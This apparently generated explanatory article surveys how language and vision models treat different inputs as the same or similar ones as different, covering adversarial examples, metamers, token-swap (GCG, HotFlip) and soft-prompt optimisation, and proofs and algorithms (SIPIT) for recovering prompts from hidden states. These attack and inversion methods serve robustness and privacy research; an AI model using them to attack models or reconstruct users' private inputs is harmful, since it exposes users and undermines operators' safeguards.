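# Generating fluent texts that a language model treats as the same or as different

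## How a language model can treat two texts as the same or as different

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The model computes with numbers derived from the text, while people go by what the text means, so it can treat texts as alike when people consider them different, and vice versa. For example, it may produce nearly the same output for a clear instruction and a string of gibberish, or opposite outputs for two sentences that any reader would call equivalent. Since the late 2010s, researchers have constructed such texts on purpose, some to attack models and others to find out which properties of a text a model's output depends on.

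### From text to answer

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands to well over a hundred thousand entries. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) describes this process as a running sum, in which the model keeps one vector at every token position and each layer adds two updates to it. The attention update brings in information from earlier positions, and the other update transforms the vector at its own position. The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state, so a text of 20 tokens in a model with 30 layers produces 600 hidden states.

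After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. To write a reply, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

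### Levels of sameness

"The same output" can refer to any stage of this process, and the stages differ a great deal in how much they demand.

Matching hidden states are the strictest requirement. If two texts produce the same final-layer vector at their last position, their next-token distributions must be identical, because the model computes the distribution from that vector alone. This guarantee covers only the next token, because the model attends to the earlier positions again when it computes the one after. Researchers usually accept hidden states that agree within a tolerance. Whether two prompts can ever produce exactly the same hidden state is a separate mathematical question.

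A looser requirement is that the distributions be close. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q it is the sum, over all tokens x, of P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)). The unit is the nat, and the value is zero only if P and Q are identical. Suppose a model has just three possible next tokens, and four texts lead to these distributions:

| Text | "yes" | "no" | "maybe" | KL divergence from text A | Top token |
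|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | yes |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.027 | yes |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.21 | no |
| D | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.59 | yes |

For text B, the sum is 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 · ln(1), or 0.108 − 0.081 + 0 = 0.027 nats. Text C diverges more from A and has a different top token. Text D diverges even more but has the same top token as A. Measuring the divergence therefore can't replace checking whether the top token changed, or vice versa. The divergence also depends on direction, since it is 0.21 nats from A to C and 0.23 nats from C to A.

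The same measure works for whole replies. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) sample replies to one prompt and average the difference between each reply's log-probability under that prompt and under another. A reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so small differences add up. A divergence of 0.027 nats at each of 100 tokens comes to 2.7 nats for the reply, so figures for whole replies are not comparable with figures for single tokens.

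Many experiments compare only the model's answers. If the program always takes the top token, the answer is "yes" after texts A, B and D. If it samples at random, two draws after text A match only 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), and a draw after A matches a draw after B 49% of the time. One matching reply is therefore weak evidence of whether a model treats two texts alike.

Labels are even coarser. A classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative must give the same label to a huge number of unrelated texts, and this isn't a defect.

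Similarity models are a special case because their output is a measure of sameness. Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) distinguish two designs in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*. In one, the model takes both texts joined together and scores them directly. In the other, it turns each text into a single vector, and the score comes from a formula such as cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the vectors. Two texts count as "the same" if their score is high enough, or higher than the scores of competing texts.

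### Four combinations of human and model judgment

Once the level of sameness is clear, any pair of texts falls into one of four cells.

| | Same output from the model | Different output from the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Same to people** | The model handles a paraphrase or a trivial change correctly | Adversarial example |
| **Different to people** | Collision | The model separates different texts correctly |

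Adversarial examples are the better-known failure. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define an adversarial example as an altered input that is within a small distance of a correctly classified original but that the model labels differently. This definition assumes that such a small change does not alter the correct label. In text, the change may be a single character.

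Song and colleagues call collisions, which are dissimilar inputs with similar outputs, the "inverse" of adversarial examples. The same cell holds invariance-based adversarial examples, in which a small change alters the correct label but not the model's label. It usually also holds model metamers, which match a reference input at a chosen internal stage. Tramèr and colleagues are right to require a small change, because without that limit, and with only the final label to compare, an attacker could pick any picture of another digit that the classifier already gets wrong. The same caution applies to text, where a collision that preserves a full distribution over replies is much more informative than one that preserves a yes-or-no label.

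"Different to people" is harder to apply when one of the texts is unreadable. Tramèr and colleagues put inputs that no person can label in a garbage class, which they exclude from their definition of an invariance-based example. An unreadable string that works like a readable instruction would fall into that class. It is still reasonable to call the string and the instruction different, since a reader learns what to do only from the instruction. But a collision between two readable texts is more worrying, because people actually write readable text.

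### Fluency and perplexity

Fluency means how natural a text is. Human judges can rate it, or a language model can score it. The standard score is perplexity, which *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) gives as:

PPL = exp( −(1/T) · Σ ln p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) )

Here T is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Some papers report the average itself, and 3 nats per token corresponds to a perplexity of about 20.

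Low perplexity means that the text is predictable to the scoring model. Predictable text is often natural, but repetitive text is predictable too. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) examined text from models that they had pushed towards chosen topics. They found a rank correlation of zero between perplexity and fluency as rated by a large language model, whose ratings agreed substantially with those of human raters. One model kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", the kind of text that scores as highly predictable. Original, fluent sentences, such as one comparing a sound to "the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer", tended to score worse. A cruder measure, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, tracked fluency far better, with a correlation of 0.81. That measure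 might do less well on text with subtler faults than repetition.

Perplexity is least trustworthy when a search has optimised it. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026), Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues altered English sentences to make them hard to translate, then repaired them by minimising perplexity under the model Qwen 2.5-72B. The repaired texts had an average perplexity of 68.5, close to the originals' 69.3, but human ratings on a five-point scale fell from 4.0 to 2.4 for grammaticality and from 4.4 to 2.8 for plausibility. A variant that swapped only whole words had a perplexity of 225, yet raters scored it slightly higher than the repaired texts.

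The text with the lowest perplexity is not always the most human-like. In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), human-written reference texts had a perplexity of 23.69 under the older model GPT-2, while rewrites by the model Mistral-7B had a perplexity of 9.03.

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for part of this gap. A sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message, as well as on whether it is grammatical. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely mention several moons. Among unrelated English sentences, no probability-based score ranked a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one more than 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency.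 When paired sentences had nearly the same message, the models gave the grammatical one a higher probability about 80% of the time. The difference is moderate, but it supports the view that perplexity is safer for comparing two texts with the same content than as a fixed cut-off for naturalness.

### Why text is hard to optimise

To build a collision or an adversarial example, a researcher defines a loss, a number that falls as the text gets closer to the goal, and then searches for a text that makes the loss small. This is routine for images, because the gradient shows how the loss changes when each pixel gets slightly brighter or darker, and the researcher can repeatedly adjust the pixels to lower it. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't work on tokens because they can't be changed in such small steps. For example, no token is one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog".

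Trying every possible text is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ texts of ten tokens, and even testing every single-token change to one of them would take about 320,000 runs of the model. Researchers therefore rely on three tools, which later work combines.

### Token-swap search

Token-swap search represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. Looking up a token's embedding is equivalent to multiplying this vector by the table of all embeddings, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins explain in *ADAPT* (2025). Because this multiplication is differentiable, the loss has a gradient with respect to the vector, with an entry for every token in the vocabulary, including those absent from the text. Subtracting the current token's entry from a candidate's entry gives an estimate of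 how the loss would change after the swap. If the current token's entry is 0.1 and the candidate's is −0.8, the estimate is −0.9. Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced the method in *HotFlip* (2017) to fool text classifiers. It uses one backward pass through the model instead of a forward pass for every possible swap, according to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021).

The most widely used version is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG:

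1. Start from any text, even a random one.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards once to estimate the effect of every token at every position.
3. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the best estimates, typically a few hundred.
4. Create a batch of candidate texts, each with one random swap from the shortlist.
5. Run the model on every candidate, keep the one with the lowest true loss, and return to step 2.

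Step 5 is necessary because the estimate is rough, since a gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change and a swap is a larger one. Cardoso and colleagues measured the error while searching for texts that strongly activate chosen latents, which are learned directions in a model's activations that tend to respond to one kind of content. Swaps near the top of the gradient ranking were hardly more likely to help than those further down the shortlist, although they supplied a disproportionate share of the total gain. The search also gets stuck. Runs from the same starting text ended at quite different activations, with a median spread equal to a fifth of the highest activation recorded for ordinary text. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no suitable text exists.

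Token-swap search produces gibberish when nothing in the loss rewards readable text. Researchers can add a penalty for high perplexity, but the text then does worse on the original objective. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for prompts that would best predict a set of outputs from a model with a hidden prompt. The loss was 0.523 with no prompt. GCG, a token-swap search, lowered it to 0.470, but its prompts averaged 11.7 nats per token, close to the 11.9 for a uniform guess among 150,000 tokens. A fluency penalty cut that average to 4.4, compared with 2.8 for the original prompts, but it raised the loss to 0.517, which erased almost nine-tenths of the improvement.

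### Beam search

Beam search builds a text from left to right and gets its fluency from the model's own predictions. In the form that Cardoso and colleagues describe, it needs no gradients:

1. Keep a set of partial texts, called the beam.
2. For each one, sample several tokens that the model considers likely to come next, and append each to its own copy.
3. Compute the loss of every extended text and keep the best few as the new beam.
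4. Repeat until the texts reach the desired length.

Beam search is fast because a single forward pass both scores a text and supplies the probabilities for its next token. However, it never revises an early token that turned out badly, and it can miss a useful token to which the model assigns low probability in context. Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG reached the higher activation on 56% of 486 latents and beam search on 44%. The two methods tended to fail on different latents, which is a good reason to combine them.

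### Soft prompts

The remaining tool gives up on words altogether. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that takes the place of token embeddings at the model's input. The vectors can hold any values, so small steps are possible again:

1. Fill the sequence with random numbers. Hu, Koyejo and Potts use 128 vectors in their main experiments.
2. Run the model and compute the loss.
3. Adjust the vectors slightly along the gradient, leaving the model itself unchanged.
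4. Repeat until the loss stops falling.

Akar uses the same freedom to estimate an upper bound on what any text could achieve. The vectors are hard to turn back into language. Replacing each one with its nearest token can produce a few words related to the task, but the string as a whole is largely uninterpretable. A soft prompt with a low loss proves that some input to the model has the desired effect, but not that any sentence does.

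## Two opposite kinds of adversarial example in image and sound models

Researchers first studied excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance side by side in models that classify images and sounds. Images and sounds are easy to optimise, and people can judge them quickly. Researchers working on text later adopted the definitions and several of the methods.

### Changing the picture but not the output

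Ordinary adversarial examples show that a classifier reacts to changes that don't matter. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that classifiers also ignore important changes.

Most networks discard information on the way to an answer, which makes it hard to see what they ignore. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can also run backwards, from the numbers to the image. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 1,000 of these numbers are the logits, the scores that softmax turns into class probabilities. The classifier makes no use of the rest. The attack has three steps:

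1. Run image A through the network and keep its logits.
2. Run image B through the network and keep its unused numbers.
3. Combine the two and run the network backwards to produce a new image.

The new image looks like B, but the network gives it exactly the same probabilities as A for all 1,000 classes. The network's top guess was wrong for 29.5% of test photographs, compared with 30.4% for ResNet18, a standard network. Gradient descent produced the same failure in a standard network that can't run backwards, although the logits were only approximately equal.

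Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem largely to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which penalises a low probability for the correct class. Once a few cues are enough to predict the label, the loss does not train the network to use any others. To demonstrate this, they added a pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that indicated which digit it was. Networks trained on these images made no errors on the training set. On test images without the pixel, the invertible network got 57% of the digits wrong and a standard one 74%, although the digits were intact.

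Their remedy uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the label y, the image x, the logits z_s and the unused numbers z_n:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n)

If the unused numbers contain no information about the label, the first term on the right is zero and the logits must contain all of it. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier to predict the label from the unused numbers, and trained the main network to make that classifier fail. This cut the invertible network's error from 57% to 35%.

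The 2018 definition sets no limit on how much an image may change, so one image can be both kinds of adversarial example. Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a dog "cat". The picture is an ordinary adversarial example when compared with a correctly labelled dog picture, and an invariance-based one when compared with a correctly labelled cat picture.

### Why the two errors trade off

The usual defence against small changes is adversarial training. At each training step, a search finds the small change to an image that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns to give the altered image its original label. "Small" means within a fixed limit, such as a maximum number of changed pixels or a maximum change to any one pixel.

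Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) argued in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that this kind of robustness can increase the opposite error, in which a classifier gives the same label to inputs with different meanings. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust to small changes but ignores meaning entirely. A more realistic classifier might round every pixel to black or white before classifying a digit. Rounding erases most small changes, but it can also turn two images that people read as a 1 and a 4 into the same image.

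The underlying problem is that the pixel distance between two images doesn't match the difference in their meaning. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when just 20 pixels change. Moving the same 3 slightly to one side might change 60 pixels. No limit on the changes a network ignores guarantees that it classifies both images correctly. A network trained to ignore changes of up to 10 pixels may still misclassify the shifted 3, while one that ignores changes of up to 60 pixels gets the shifted 3 right but must also classify the 5 as a 3.

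A better distance measure would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect one is as hard as the original task. If a measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, a classifier could copy the label of the nearest known example.

### Testing the trade-off with people

To test the argument on handwritten digits, the researchers took a test image and found the most similar training image of another digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. They then made the test image more like that training image, within a set limit. Forty people judged the results, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. This happened for 55 of 100 images when the attack minimised the number of changed pixels. When every pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the rate was 37%, though it reached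 88% for images that one of the researchers edited by hand.

The 2019 evidence that robust networks do worse on such images was weak. On the successful pixel-count attacks, five robust networks agreed with the new human label 27% to 58% of the time, and the undefended baseline agreed 54% of the time. In the 2020 paper by the same five researchers, the robust networks' scores were unchanged but the undefended network scored 80%, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the baseline. Stronger evidence came in 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with increasingly large limits and found that agreement with people fell as the limit rose. Even networks with a limit below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

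They also tested a network that was mathematically proven to keep the same label for 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the hand-edited images, which stayed within that limit, the network agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even when an edit had turned the digit into a different one.

Ordinary test scores don't reveal this problem because standard datasets are unusually clean. In this dataset, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the robust networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large limits still did worse than an undefended network. The direct evidence is also limited to digits, the only image task on which networks had become robust to large changes. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues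 argue from examples. In one, a goldfinch is replaced with a pineapple, and by a standard measure the change is no larger than harmless random noise.

### Model metamers

In human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same colour. Feather, in *Metamers of Deep Networks Reveal Divergence From Human Perceptual Systems*, applied the idea to image and speech networks in 2019, and Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, developed it into a broad test. They made each metamer as follows:

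1. Feed a natural image or recording to the network and record the activations A at a chosen stage.
2. Start a new input from random noise and record its activations A′ at the same stage.
3. Use gradient descent to adjust the new input until ‖A − A′‖/‖A‖, the relative difference, is very small.

Each stage computes only from the one before it, so two inputs that match closely at one stage also match closely at every later stage, including the final answer. They may still differ at earlier stages. Unlike the attacks on digits, the search isn't designed to make the input look like something else, so any remaining differences are ones the chosen stage doesn't detect.

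People then sorted each image into one of 16 categories, where guessing is right about 6% of the time, or picked the spoken word from 793 options. Feather and colleagues tested recognition rather than asking people to judge whether two examples were the same, because the networks had learned only to recognise things. A person comparing two images might notice a background change that is irrelevant to recognition.

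Metamers from early stages were easy to recognise and looked or sounded much like the originals. Recognition fell at later stages, and for the last stages of standard image networks it was close to chance, although the networks still classified the metamers correctly. Many of these images looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern. The two speech networks showed a similar decline. Feather and colleagues also tried several changes to the image networks:

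| Change to the network or its training | Effect on human recognition of metamers |
|---|---|
| Much larger training sets | Still near chance at the latest stages |
| Training without labels | Some gains at middle stages; still poor at the end |
| Training on images with altered textures | No improvement |
| Adversarial training | Clear improvement, but late-stage metamers still harder to recognise than natural images |
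| Training with random changes of the same size | No comparable improvement |
| Filters that remove fine detail before the network shrinks its internal image | Large improvement at middle stages, little at the end |

Adversarial training helped here but made the digit classifiers worse. The two findings are compatible because the digit attacks make a small, meaningful change and check only the final label, while a metamer must match a whole stage of activations and can differ from the original by any amount. Tramèr and colleagues note that earlier work had found the same contrast, since it is hard to find images of different classes that give a robust network nearly equal logits. The limits on the changes used in training also differed. Some of the image networks were trained against changes of up to 4/255 or 8/255 per pixel (about 0.02 to 0.03), which rarely alter what a photograph shows.

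However, greater robustness doesn't reliably mean more recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness and recognisability across 25 adversarially trained image networks. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested robust classifiers more directly in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They generated images that one robust classifier confidently put in one class and a second put in another, then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each of the four classifiers used to make the images agreed with people about half the time. The design largely guarantees this, because each choice agreed with exactly one of the two classifiers, so the pair's agreement rates must average 50%. A more informative result is that 17 other robust classifiers, which weren't used to make the images, agreed with people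 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

### Quirks of single models

To test whether networks share the invariances that make late-stage metamers look like noise, Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to all the other networks. The other networks usually also failed to recognise the metamers that people failed to recognise, with correlations of at least 0.86 for both images and sounds. Much of the mismatch with people therefore seems to come from invariances specific to the network that produced the metamer.

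If so, matching several networks at once should cancel some of the quirks. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried this by switching the search from one network to the next every few steps. With a set of four convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, late-stage metamers stayed recognisable. Sets of transformers, which compare all parts of an image with one another, did worse. Adversarially trained transformers gave natural-looking images, but other networks often misclassified them.

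These recognition scores came from about 25 other networks, and Lukas and colleagues report no experiment with human judges. Feather and colleagues' correlation makes networks a reasonable substitute, but they found it in metamers of single networks. An image optimised against several networks may carry over to others through features that people don't see, as adversarial examples made with several networks do. It is plausible that people recognise such metamers more easily, but this still needs to be tested with people.

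Some quirks are also shared by whole families of networks. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (Ono, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict brain responses from the features of image networks. Each metamer was matched to all the models in one of 15 families. On a scale where 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated images, the average mismatch was 0.09 within the family and 0.41 in other families. Matching several similar models is therefore a weaker check than matching models of different kinds.

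The search method also affects which images are found. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a search without gradients that found images to which the late layers of standard networks are invariant. Other networks recognised these images far more often than they recognised late-stage metamers. A search that starts from noise may therefore find the noisier members of a large and varied set of images that a network treats as equivalent, so noisy metamers don't prove that the whole set is noise.

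### What carries over to text

The trade-off should apply to text, because counting changed words is as crude a measure as counting changed pixels. Adding "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word. A model trained to ignore every one-word change would have to ignore the addition of "not". As with images and sound, human judges are needed, and it is useful to check a matched pair on a different kind of model.

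Matching a middle stage guarantees less in a language model than in Feather and colleagues' networks. In their networks, a match covers the entire stage, so everything after it matches too. In a language model, two prompts may share a hidden state at their last position in a middle layer and still diverge, because the next layer also uses the hidden states at earlier positions. A similar guarantee would require a match at every position.

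Gradient descent from noise works on soft prompts but not directly on words, though it can be adapted to discrete inputs. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made metamers for networks that process graphs, whose features are often 0 or 1. Their search feeds the network only zeros and ones but computes gradients as if the values could vary smoothly. This is easier than generating text, because any pattern of zeros and ones is a valid input but very few strings of tokens are sentences.

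Researchers who search for text must therefore decide whether to require fluency. Feather and colleagues faced a similar choice with images. They found that a preference for smooth images helped people recognise the metamers more often, but left it out of the main test because it hides how far a network's invariances stray from human ones. Requiring fluency can reveal readable texts that a model confuses, which matter most in practice, but it likewise hides the unreadable strings that the model treats as equivalent.

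## The proof that different prompts leave different internal states

The strictest match a search for indistinguishable texts could aim for is an identical hidden state at the last position, which guarantees an identical next-token distribution. Such matches might seem easy to find, because language models are transformers, and several operations in a transformer can give the same output for different inputs. For example, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the results by their spread, so it turns (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) into the same vector.

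*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never end in the same hidden state. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The merging operations don't contradict the theorem. Prompts are sequences of tokens, so there are only finitely many up to a given length, and an operation can merge infinitely many vectors without merging any two that come from prompts.

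*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) likewise distinguishes real token sequences, on which language models are invertible, from arbitrary inputs, on which they are not. The theorem therefore doesn't extend to soft prompts. A soft prompt of 128 vectors contains 128 times as many adjustable numbers as one hidden state, so many soft prompts must lead to the same state.

### The theorem and its proof

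Suppose the vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, the model's initial parameters are drawn at random from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, and training takes any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Write r(s; θ) for the last hidden state that prompt s produces in a model with parameters θ. The theorem is that, with probability one, r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ) for every pair of different prompts s and s′. Exceptions are still possible, but they have probability zero, just as a random number between 0 and 1 could be exactly 0.5 but has probability zero of being so.

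The proof first holds the prompt fixed and treats the hidden state as a function of the parameters. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials, exponentials and softmax are real-analytic, and so is layer normalisation, because a small constant prevents division by zero. Combining real-analytic functions gives another real-analytic function. The activation function ReLU, max(0, x), is not real-analytic because it has a kink at zero. Nikolaou and colleagues checked the activation functions in 18 well-known models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, and found that all are real-analytic.

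Next, take two prompts and define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

which is zero exactly when the prompts collide. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume. Imagine a model with two parameters, a and b, in which one prompt produces the state a and the other produces b². The prompts collide only where a = b². That is a curve with no area, and a random choice of a and b will miss it. If the states were max(0, a) and max(0, b) instead, both would be zero whenever neither parameter is positive, which is true on a quarter of the plane. This is why the proof needs real-analytic functions.

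The proof must still show that h is not zero everywhere, which takes only one parameter setting that gives the two prompts different last hidden states. If the prompts have different last tokens or different lengths, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off all the layers. The last hidden state is then the last token's embedding plus a vector for its position, and they choose values that make this sum differ between the prompts. If the prompts differ only earlier on, the researchers set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first mismatch and picks up information about the token there. Since the number of prompt pairs is finite, the collision sets of all the pairs together still have no volume.

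Training could in principle undo this by moving a whole region of parameters into the collision set. A gradient descent step with step size η and loss L replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ). The step can flatten a region only where its Jacobian determinant, the factor by which it locally scales volume, is zero. This determinant is also real-analytic, so a single non-zero value confines its zeros to a set without volume. When all the parameters are zero, the second derivatives that Nikolaou and colleagues calculate give a determinant of

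(1 − η²‖w‖²)^d

Here d is the dimension of the hidden state, and w is the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the distribution the model is trained to predict. The length of w is always below 1, so any step size below 1 makes the determinant positive. Parameters that start outside the collision set therefore stay outside it, with probability one, after any finite number of steps. The same argument covers training on small batches of examples.

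### Exceptions and real arithmetic

One can easily build a model in which different prompts leave the same internal state. If two tokens have exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other never changes a hidden state. Another way is to give two positions the same position vector and suppress every other signal about word order. Both constructions need exact ties, which random initialisation and ordinary training have zero probability of producing.

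The architecture needs only hidden states with at least four entries and at least one attention head per layer. The proof's assumption that parameters are real numbers is harder to satisfy, because a computer stores them on a finite grid. Such a grid has no volume, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to any model that runs on a computer. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extended the result to every layer and to other smooth training methods, such as the optimiser Adam. The extension also assumes real numbers, and it doesn't cover gradient clipping, weight clipping or low-precision updates, which are common in practice.

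A count shows that the difference matters. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, there are 2^65,536 possible states. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more possible 3,900-token prompts than states, so some of these prompts must share exactly the same last hidden state. Counting does not provide a way to find such a pair.

### Looking for collisions

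Nikolaou and colleagues searched for collisions with 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, a mixed text collection and Python code. They compared the last hidden states of all pairs, about 5 billion comparisons, in the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 model families and in four other models. They set the collision threshold at a distance of 10⁻⁶ and found no collisions in any layer. These are the smallest distances in the four other models:

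| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Von Strauss found a similar increase in distance with depth in Llama and Qwen models, but the hidden states also get longer with depth. Relative to their average length, the distances stayed roughly stable, so the increase doesn't mean that later layers separate prompts better.

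A random sample of 100,000 prompts is a weak test, because it covers a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and most of the sampled ones have little in common. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. By their count, this gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions. The closest pairs they inspected were pieces of Python code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

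They also built pairs of prompts that should lead to the same next token. Some asked for a translation or a sum after a few worked examples, and differed only in the symbol between question and answer, such as "->" or ":". Others began with 50 tokens of random Wikipedia text and ended with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", after which the models predicted "dog". The smallest distance between last-layer hidden states in any of these tests was 2.3. This is the most useful of the experiments for building matching texts, because it shows that two prompts can lead to the same answer without having nearly the same hidden state.

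### Reading the prompt back

If every prompt has its own hidden states, the states must identify the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm SIPIT recovers it from the hidden states that one layer produces at all positions. Suppose that the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the unknown prompt is "a b":

1. Compute the first hidden state for each of a, b and c. Only a matches the stored state.
2. Keep a, and compute the second hidden state for "a a", "a b" and "a c". Only "a b" matches.

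This works because later tokens don't affect earlier hidden states. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, SIPIT needs at most a million trials, while there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. It usually needs far fewer trials because it doesn't try tokens in random order. It first uses gradients to adjust a free vector at the current position until the hidden state there approaches the stored one, then tries tokens starting with those whose embeddings are nearest to that vector. On compressed versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary on average.

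On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying the tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour per prompt. A gradient-based prompt search recovered none, but its designers built it to find prompts that work for images, not to reproduce an exact text.

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) concludes that any system that stores or transmits hidden states handles a functionally lossless copy of the user's input. This is reasonable when the system keeps the states at every position, as many do to avoid recomputing them. The last hidden state alone also identifies the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) treats efficient computation as the main remaining difficulty even when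 all the states are available.

### From hidden states to output distributions

Different hidden states could still produce the same next-token distribution. The model normalises the last state once more before computing the token scores, and this can map different vectors to the same one.

Hu and colleagues closed this gap with a short extension of the proof. The whole computation is still real-analytic, so they need only one parameter setting in which two given prompts produce different distributions. They set the first row of the matrix used to compute the scores to the normalised state of one prompt, the second row to that of the other, and all other rows to zero. The two prompts then have different top tokens. The rest of the proof still applies, so the KL divergence between the next-token distributions after two different prompts is greater than zero with probability one. In theory,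 unlimited outputs from a model are therefore enough to identify the prompt that produced them. This is the starting point for methods that recover prompts from outputs.

### Different but arbitrarily close

The theorem rules out a distance of exactly zero but sets no minimum. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) had already proved that some distances shrink towards zero. They compared a sequence of tokens with a copy in which the last token is repeated. If the model's information about position fades as tokens get further apart, the last hidden states of the two sequences get arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer. They call this representational collapse.

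It happens because attention computes a weighted average over positions, and one more token barely changes the average of a long text. For example, an attention head might average the digits of a 0 followed by a row of 1s. The average is 0.9 for 10 digits and 0.909 for 11, while it is 0.99 for 100 digits and 0.9901 for 101. Many language models use the 16-bit number format bf16, which can only represent values about 0.004 apart just below 1, so it stores the last two averages as the same number.

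Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B by asking it to count the 1s in a row of 1s. Once the row had about 50 digits, adding another 1 changed the state at the last layer by little more than the rounding error. When the digits varied, the states stayed distinct in longer rows. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

They also tested Gemini 1.5, a leading model at the time, on copying a single digit. When they asked for the last digit of a long row of 1s followed by a 0, the model began to answer "one" at around 300 digits. It did much better when the 0 came first. These errors fit the theory, but they don't prove that the hidden states had merged, since a model can fail to use a difference that its states still contain.

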